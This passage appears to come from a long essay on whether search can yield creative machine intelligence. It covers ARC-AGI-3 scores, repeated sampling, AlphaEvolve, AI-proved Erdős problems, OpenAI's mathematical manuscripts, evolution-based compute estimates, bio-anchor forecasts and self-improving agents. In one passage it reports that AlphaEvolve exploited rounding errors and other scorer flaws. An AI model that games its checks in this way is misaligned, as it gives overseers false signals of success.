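With the Provider Adapter, reducing the effort from maximum to none lowers Astra's score by about two points. Switching to the Standard harness at maximum effort lowers it by 36. Retaining its earlier work seems to have mattered much more than how long it reasoned about each move.

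Comparisons between models can also be misleading when their harnesses differ. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how retained reasoning and condensed histories also helped Sol. The software project Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with the project's own harness, but this is a developer's figure for its own product.

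At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, and says brute-force approaches still do. A frontier model either fails to understand a game or understands it and plays about as efficiently as a person. The computing is still expensive, at about $340 per game if the $18,817 for the 99.9% run covered each of the 55 semi-private games once, compared with roughly $13 for a human participant.

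In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, added the combat rules, modelled how the guards moved, and checked its predictions against what happened. Chess programs do the same kind of search, but Astra had to write the rules first.

Astra's results weaken any argument that a machine can't search usefully until a person has listed the moves and the goal. They don't weaken Deutsch's argument about changing goals, because the designers fixed each game's goal and only hid it. ARC Prize declines to call Astra an AGI, partly because the games are deterministic and closed-ended.

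### Asking the same question thousands of times

Greenblatt relied on repeated sampling, asking a language model the same question many times and keeping an answer that passes a check. If each answer is right with probability $p$, then at least one of $k$ answers is right with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.001$, this probability is 63% for a thousand samples and 99.3% for five thousand.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many more problems a language model solves when it makes many attempts at each one. An open model tried to fix real software bugs, and automatic tests checked its fixes. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250, which beat the best single-attempt system of the time. The share of problems solved at least once often rose steadily as the number of attempts grew from one to thousands.

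The title's comparison to monkeys is misleading, because the model eliminates nearly all of the search that random typing would require. Suppose a task requires one particular program of 300 characters. A monkey typing at random on 100 keys would produce it about once in $10^{600}$ tries. If a model writes it once in 1,000 tries, finding it takes only about 1,000 samples.

Brown and colleagues also tested a poor generator, a family of older models called Pythia that had seen less code in training. The models solved none of a set of competition programming problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. In principle, they would have succeeded with enough samples, since a language model normally gives every possible string some chance of appearing.

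Removing the verifier is just as damaging. On a set of mathematics problems, raising the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 increased the share with at least one correct answer from about 83% to 98%. But accuracy stayed at about 41% when the program had to choose an answer itself, either with a model trained to rate answers or by majority vote, which the extra correct answers were too rare to win.

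Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which makes successful kinds of answer more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training lets models solve problems that the original, or base, model could not solve through repeated sampling. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. The paper concluded that the training mostly reduced the number of attempts models needed to find solutions they could already reach, and narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

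Lucky guesses complicate this result. Yue and colleagues used one contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. They anticipated this problem, so they read the reasoning behind some answers and included programming tasks, where guessing rarely works. In a 2025 reply, Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models kept an advantage even with many samples.

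*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model trained for longer on a wider range of tasks learned to solve some puzzles on which the base model had failed in every sample. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems that the base model already handled well, the range of solutions narrowed, as Yue and colleagues had found. Since a base model could eventually produce the right answer, the dispute is about how many samples are practical. A solution that appears once in a billion samples is out of reach on a normal budget, so training that makes it appear once in ten gives the model an ability it did not have in practice.

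### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, builds on its earlier attempts, whereas repeated sampling starts over each time. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score its results. Language models read some of the best programs so far and propose changes. The scorer runs the new versions, and the good ones go into a pool for later rounds.

One problem was to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48, which anyone can verify with algebra. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

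AlphaEvolve could succeed with thousands of samples from its language models, whereas FunSearch, its predecessor at DeepMind, used millions from a weaker model. In DeepMind's tests on two problems, AlphaEvolve did worse when it could not build on earlier programs, when its prompts contained less background, or when it used only a small language model. Sakana AI reported that ShinkaEvolve, a similar system it released later in 2025, found a record-level packing of circles in a square after only about 150 samples.

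In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It usually rediscovered the best known solution and sometimes improved on it. It also exploited flaws in the scoring, such as rounding errors, because a search for higher scores will find any mistake in the scorer that is easier to reach than a real solution. The researchers therefore had to write verifiers much more carefully than they would have for a human colleague.

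*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares several code-evolution systems with simpler methods, including independent sampling from a language model. The simpler methods did as well or better, which casts doubt on how much the evolutionary machinery matters. On the mathematical problems, results depended mainly on how a person had set up the search space and on the knowledge in the prompt. AlphaEvolve's discoveries are still novel, but the people who posed the problems supplied a good part of the guidance.

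### Sixty-eight open problems

AlphaEvolve searches for an object that a program can score, such as a packing of circles, but most open mathematical problems require a proof of a general statement. Researchers can check such proofs with Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested language models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, picked the most interesting and difficult ones that were still open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no human help. It had to prove or disprove the exact statement in Lean.

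Astra settled two of the 68 problems, while four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with bigger budgets, and reported everything it solved.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
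| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. If each attempt had even a 2% chance of success, all 172 would fail only about 3% of the time. Astra solved two problems every time and failed on most others every time, so repetition helped only with the few it solved some of the time. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

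Better models made a much bigger difference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, and that many of the solutions came from a stronger OpenAI model that was not yet public. By contrast, extra tools for organising the search, such as helper agents and a library of mathematical papers, had made no difference to models' accuracy on a related set of conjectures.

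Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of $n$ whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Powers of two work, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller maximum. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best earlier construction brought it down to about 22% of $2^n$, and Astra proved that the fraction can be arbitrarily small. Listing sets one by one could never have settled this, because the claim is about arbitrarily large sets, and Astra's proof doesn't specify how large $n$ has to be. A search has to go through proofs instead, which Lean makes possible by checking them.

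On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom think Astra's six disproofs of Problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of Problem 126 also contain three. A program that had only memorised a solution would be unlikely to produce different arguments, and in any case nobody had published a solution.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, which OpenAI sells to the public. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that nearly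 every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks people should treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

If the account is right, most of these results did not come from a huge number of attempts at each problem. An earlier result from the same model, on whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, did come from a large search. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the problem. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* puts the time at 88 hours, plus 17 for translation into Lean and checking. If every agent ran throughout, the search used about a century of machine time, which is still only enough to try a tiny fraction of the possible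 proofs.

Some of the manuscripts have been checked more thoroughly than others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Mint adds that OpenAI revised 14 more. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with Lean code at the time of the release. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unchecked ones contain errors, possibly serious ones.

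One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes this as a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis and notes that mathematicians had not confirmed it. This result is the closest a machine has come to passing the test Deutsch proposed. It was one of the few produced outside OpenAI's usual procedure, and people edited the paper to make it readable.

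It is easier to check that a theorem is true than to check that anyone understands why. Even after Lean verifies a proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result and the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its model may have found two different proofs.

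Outsiders also can't tell which problems were hard for the model. Fewer than one in ten of the 4,000 problems appear in the release, and OpenAI has not identified the ones the model failed to solve. Some results were evidently within reach of weaker models. Bañuelos (2026) reports in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that Constantin Kogler, a young researcher, spent ten days with a colleague understanding and rewriting a proof that Astra had found in September, then saw a proof of the same conjecture in OpenAI's release.

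### Whether the results are original

Some mathematicians have no doubt that the work is creative by ordinary standards. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote of the zeta-function result, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the beginning of a new era. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Steven Strogatz on a claim about multiplying large matrices. The time needed grows as a power of their size, and the manuscript lowers the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method, applied repeatedly, gives an exponent of only about 2.79. Neither 2.37 nor 2.25 is of practical use yet, but a general argument lowered the exponent much more than a search for one good small method did.

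Others think the systems are making clever use of other people's ideas. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* relays the New York Times's question of whether these systems think creatively or only complete the final steps after borrowing ideas from human mathematicians. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof used an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Two mathematicians working on the problem also alleged that OpenAI had learned of their unpublished progress and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. People are also cautious because of an earlier false claim. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found solutions already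 in print.

Bloom, who exposed that mistake, considers many of the Erdős problems that machines solved first to be obscure, and says their solutions slightly modified known techniques. But he calls the solutions to three famous ones "a watershed moment". He and Adamczewski also warn that a small adjustment everyone had missed can solve an open problem, and that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. People also borrow heavily from earlier work, as Darwin did from Malthus, so using known techniques can't by itself disqualify a machine.

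A more serious complaint is that the papers add little to understanding. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter warning that AI companies could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts "AI garbage", according to Infobae, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. By Deutsch's standard, a proof that nobody can follow establishes that something is true without explaining it. The writing may be at fault rather than the proof. Bloom has already recast Astra's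 disproof of Problem 1 in terms he found more natural.

Adamczewski and Bloom also stress that their test measures solving problems, not finding them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. If models are weak at finding problems, that would support Deutsch, who says human thinking is primarily about choosing what to pursue. But the evidence for this weakness is less clear now that several mathematicians, according to Infobae, suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the questions in the release. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions, because they are so specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked.

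### How much the successes depend on checking

Enumeration couldn't have found these proofs, even though Lean is as good a verifier as an exhaustive search could have. An exhaustive list would include every one of them, but Lloyd's universe-sized computer could list strings of only about 82 characters, and a research proof in Lean is vastly longer.

The same results fit the guided-search view well, since better generators repeatedly reduced the number of attempts needed. They also strengthen the sceptic's reply that the creativity lies in the generator. If a model proves a theorem from one prompt, any search happens within its reasoning, where it may try an idea, find a flaw and start again. That resembles what Newell and Simon described, but it doesn't explain how the model comes up with an idea worth trying.

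Almost all this evidence comes from puzzles, programs and mathematics, where a machine can easily check the answer. Such checks help during training as well as during the search. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that models can learn from their mistakes when answers are clearly right or wrong. Nobody has a comparable check for novels or theories of history, so progress in mathematics is weak evidence about them.

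Mathematics is less favourable to machine search without a formal check. On October 26 OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. It has not released the 1,147-page proof, which a committee of five physicists is holding back because they "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

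## Searching for the design of a mind, and the forecasts built on it

Proposals for brute force often confuse a machine that thinks by searching with a search for a machine that thinks in some other way. AIXI thinks by searching, since it enumerates possible futures every time it acts. A search over designs has to succeed only once. It tries programs until one of them can think, and that program might be as selective as the chess master who considered 44 positions. Such a search wouldn't need to list every possible future, which nobody can do.

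### The argument from evolution

Natural selection is the best reason to think a search over designs could work, because it has already produced creative minds. It involves no understanding or planning. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and after about four billion years the results included humans. A computer that ran the same kind of process for long enough could presumably produce a creative mind again, without anyone knowing how creativity works. This would get around Deutsch's demand that programmers have a theory of creativity before they begin. Deutsch himself calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought starting anywhere.

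The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both defended arguments of this kind. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions. In the first, evolution's success is evidence that the problem isn't extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it in their own way, as they built aircraft after seeing birds fly. In the second, engineers rerun evolution on fast computers. Only the second relies on computing power instead of insight, so its supporters need to estimate how much computing power it would take.

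Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than organisms, because testing each candidate takes most of the computation in artificial evolution. For a mind, that probably means simulating a brain while it develops and learns. The world has about $10^{19}$ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, there are $10^{24}$ insect neurons, which they multiply by ten to include all other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second takes between about one and $10^{10}$ operations, depending on the level of detail. They conclude that a computer would have to perform between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations a second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, although multiplying their inputs gives a lower end nearer $10^{34}$. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform $10^{16}$.

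Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep occurring. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they know of no good way to choose between these figures and doubt that the savings would be large enough.

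### Whether Earth was lucky

These estimates assume that one run of evolution on one planet would be enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that intelligence evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would look back on an unbroken series of successes, just as we do. Our existence proves that evolution can produce intelligence, but it may be no evidence of how often it does. If success is that rare, a computer would have to simulate vast numbers of planets.

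Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Heads and tails are equally likely until you see your room number, which makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more people in them. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and the room number brings the odds back to even.

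Under the Self-Indication Assumption, intelligence is $10^{1000}$ times as likely to evolve often as to evolve rarely, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to learning so much about the world from so little observation. Without this assumption, the argument needs evidence that our own existence doesn't guarantee we would see.

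Getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal probably didn't take extraordinary luck, because it also happened outside our own lineage. We were bound to find intelligence among our own ancestors, since otherwise we wouldn't be here to look, but we weren't bound to find it anywhere else. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use independently. Crows also evolved considerable intelligence on a separate branch from ours. Shulman and Bostrom warn, however, that an octopus brain might be like a chess program, good at specific tasks but no help in building a general intelligence.

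The timing of evolution also suggests how many very improbable steps intelligence required. Suppose there were $n$, one after another. If all of them happen while a planet is habitable, the chance that they finish within the first fraction $f$ of that period is $f^n$. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion, so $f$ is 0.8. With seven steps, the chance of finishing this early is $0.8^7$, or 21%, which matches a figure from the economist Robin Hanson. With fifty, it is about one in 70,000. So there were probably only a few such steps, but the calculation puts no limit on how improbable each one was.

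This evidence moderately supports the evolution argument for the steps after the first nervous systems appeared. Nervous systems themselves may still have been a fluke, since they evolved only once. Programmers may not need to repeat that step, because they can already model individual neurons fairly well.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used evolution in a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she treated computing power as a key bottleneck in her draft report. She estimated how many operations training such a system would take, then projected the growth of available computing power to work out when there would be enough.

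Cotra based her estimates on several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor assumes that training would take as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since they first evolved, or about $10^{41}$ operations. Shulman and Bostrom's figures, which are rates for a computer that runs for a year, come to between $3 \times 10^{38}$ and $3 \times 10^{51}$ operations in total. The evolution anchor had little influence on Cotra's forecast. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, she put 65% of the weight on three anchors based on training neural networks. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends her method as a way to set limits on the date rather than pinpoint it.

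Published estimates for the largest training run so far reach about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that figure grew fivefold every year. It would reach $10^{41}$ in about 20 years. If today's run costs $1 billion and the price of computation halves every two years, the final run would cost more than a million times the world's current annual output, so growth at this rate would have to stop long before then.

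The $10^{41}$ operations also cover only the animals' brains. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the objection that simulating their surroundings could take far more computation. One reply suggests that the creatures could play fairly simple games for an enormously long time, and starts from $10^{25}$ operations per simulated second for their neurons. Using the same number for the surroundings, spread over the Earth's surface, would allow about 20 billion operations a second for each square metre. That would be enough for a detailed video game but not for chemistry, since a cubic millimetre of water contains about $3 \times 10^{19}$ molecules. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but that would again take millions of years.

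Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Nobody knows whether such an environment could be simple enough to simulate in practice and still rich enough to produce general intelligence.

### Evolution did not try everything

Even $10^{41}$ operations is a tiny number for an exhaustive search. At one operation per program, a computer could list every 136-bit program, which is only 17 typed characters long. The human genome has about 3 billion letters from an alphabet of four, so there are roughly $10^{1.8\text{ billion}}$ sequences of that length. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have ever lived. If $10^{40}$ creatures had each carried a different genome, they could have covered every possible sequence of only 66 letters.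 Baum used his estimate to argue that evolution can't have relied on brute force.

Evolution succeeded by keeping what worked and varying it, so selection guided the search even without a designer. This supports the view that selective search can produce creativity, but does not support the same claim about enumeration.

The genome also gives a rough idea of how long a program for a creative mind needs to be. It holds about 6 billion bits, less than a gigabyte, and most of that has nothing to do with the brain. But the genome works only inside a living cell, and the brain it produces needs years of experience before it can do chemistry. Levin's search would need roughly $2^{6\text{ billion}}$ steps to find a program of that length.

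### Training as a search over weights

Developers already train neural networks with gradient descent, a search that needs much less computation than evolution. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that control how strongly each part affects the next, and training is a search for good values. An evolutionary search would change some weights at random, test the new network and keep it if it did better. Gradient descent instead calculates, for every weight, whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the network's error, then adjusts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

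A network with a single weight $w$ multiplies its input by $w$. For an input of 3 the correct output is 12, but $w$ is 2, so the network outputs 6. The squared error is $(3w - 12)^2 = 36$, and its slope is $6(3w - 12) = -36$. The negative slope means that raising $w$ will reduce the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope raises $w$ from 2 to 3.8, and the output becomes 11.4. After another step it is 11.94.

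Measuring each slope by trial would take about a billion extra tests for a network with a billion weights. Backpropagation calculates all the slopes at once, with about as much computation as running the network three times. Each slope shows which way to adjust its weight. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train (Alexander, 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*), which is a billionth of a billionth of the evolution anchor.

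One reader who commented on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* called gradient descent "still a form of search". That is fair, but following the slope of the error makes the search so selective that it has almost nothing in common with enumeration. People choose the network's layout, its data and the measure of error. Gradient descent cannot easily make these choices because it needs small changes to produce small, measurable effects, whereas changing one character in a program often stops it from running.

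### Deutsch's objection to evolving minds

Deutsch considers evolving people from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual environment. If this succeeded, he writes, it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because we don't know how to reach that result without causing vast suffering along the way. Whether simulated animals can suffer is disputed, but someone who expects a simulation to produce a human-like mind can't easily be confident that the generations just before it will feel nothing. Deutsch's objection is moral and doesn't show that the experiment would fail.

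Deutsch also gives a reason why it might. In his account, our ancestors' creativity evolved because it helped them copy each other. A child who watches someone make a fire, for example, has to guess what each action is for. He argues that inventing new things can't have driven this evolution, because for hundreds of thousands of years almost nobody did it, and societies suppressed those who tried. If he is right, an experimenter who rewarded invention might select for the wrong thing, or might evolve creative creatures whose culture kept them from inventing anything. His account is speculative, since we have little evidence of how prehistoric people thought.

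### Programs that search for better programs

Researchers have searched for better learning methods without simulating any animals. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, started with empty programs and 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. Each candidate program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions, and one to learn from the right answers.

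Good programs for even a trivial task could be as rare as one in $10^{12}$. The system tested up to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core, so a thousand cores could test about $4 \times 10^{12}$ in a five-day run. Random search might barely solve the trivial task, but would be hopeless for anything much harder. The researchers used evolution instead. The system repeatedly picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population. It discovered small neural networks that learned by gradient descent, a kind of search that takes less computation than evolution. People had helped by providing operations on whole lists and grids of numbers.

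A more ambitious idea is a program that improves itself. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it finds a proof that the change will help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable version remained elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system began with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round it picked an agent from an archive, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. That agent analysed its own failures, chose an improvement and rewrote its code. The system then tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

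In 80 rounds over two weeks, the system raised the share of tasks it solved on one benchmark from 20% to 50%. It needed so few rounds because a language model proposed the changes, whereas AutoML-Zero made them at random. Keeping an archive of earlier versions also helped. The system made less progress when it could build only on its latest version, and the best agent descended from two that had scored worse than their parents.

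The Darwin Gödel Machine, however, improved only the software around its language model, for example by adding more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task before choosing one. Its method of choosing improvements was fixed and designed for programming. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the performance of whole lines of descent to guide its evolution.

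In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the system rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. The system learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, and its accuracy on new papers rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing handmade reviewer. Part of the gain was trivial, because the first agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. The unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine typically scored zero on the same task. A version that people had adapted by hand scored 59%, which was not significantly different from the new system's result. The improved procedure also helped with grading mathematical proofs, a task that was not used to develop it. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement, and people still chose the tests and most of the rules of the search.

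### How forecasters estimate dates now

Cotra's 2020 forecast centred on the 2050s. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved it earlier, to a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included surprisingly fast progress and a lower bar for what counts as transformative. She later put the median at around 2031 or 2032, though for a considerably weaker milestone.

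Alexander thinks the original forecast failed mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra came fairly close on spending and chip prices, but she expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more effective each year, and later measurements put the figure at 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant her forecast had effective computing power growing 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 600 and 140,000. Alexander reports that dropping the evolution anchor and the others, and using only the most plausible one, based on the human brain, barely changes the result.

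Most current forecasts rely on what AI systems can do rather than on how much computation evolution used. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Forecasters extrapolate growth in this length to tasks long enough for machines to take over much of AI research. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projects that the length will double every 170 days and that models will complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years. That requires between eight and nine doublings, and the post expresses limited confidence in extrapolating so far.

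The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its original model relied on METR's measurements, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) adds evidence on revenue and on how much AI speeds up researchers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* compares the group's best-known scenario with actual events and concludes that, at the pace observed, the scenario's last stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

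These forecasts assume that guided search, by people and increasingly by machines, will keep improving AI at roughly its recent rate. None assumes that anyone will rerun evolution or list every program.

### Whether anyone can forecast the date

Someone who agrees with Deutsch can reject all these dates. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had, predicting when it will arrive means predicting the growth of knowledge, which Popper thought impossible. A trend in the length of coding tasks would not help predict when somebody will explain creativity.

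Forecasters can reply that they predict the rate of progress, not its content. A publisher can estimate how many novels will arrive next year without being able to write any of them. Alexander argues that progress since 2020 has been smooth and measurable, and that no new paradigm has disrupted the forecasts.

His own diagnosis gives some support to the other side. Cotra was nearly right about money and chips but badly wrong about algorithmic progress, the part of her model that depended most on new ideas. She had based that estimate mostly on one paper about image recognition and said she had spent the least time on it. But better data would have brought her forecast much closer to what forecasters now expect. That agreement would be weaker evidence than a successful prediction of AGI, because forecasters may all be wrong in the same way about what AGI requires.

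Unpredictable ideas also don't make a late date more likely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's report partly because he expected a new paradigm to make her calculations irrelevant, and he concluded that AGI would come sooner than she thought. Alexander's "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" is the mistake of reasoning that because a forecast could be wrong, nothing unusual will happen.

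Deutsch's argument is stronger against a precise date than against a range of probabilities, because a forecaster who gives a range can reserve some probability for a crucial idea being missing. How much to reserve depends on whether current methods can produce general intelligence, which is what Deutsch and the forecasters disagree about. More data on task lengths will settle the disagreement only if the trend breaks or machines start doing the things Deutsch says they can't.

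Planning can start before there is an answer. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* describes writing a report that focused mainly on a flowchart of possible paths and how to respond to different events.
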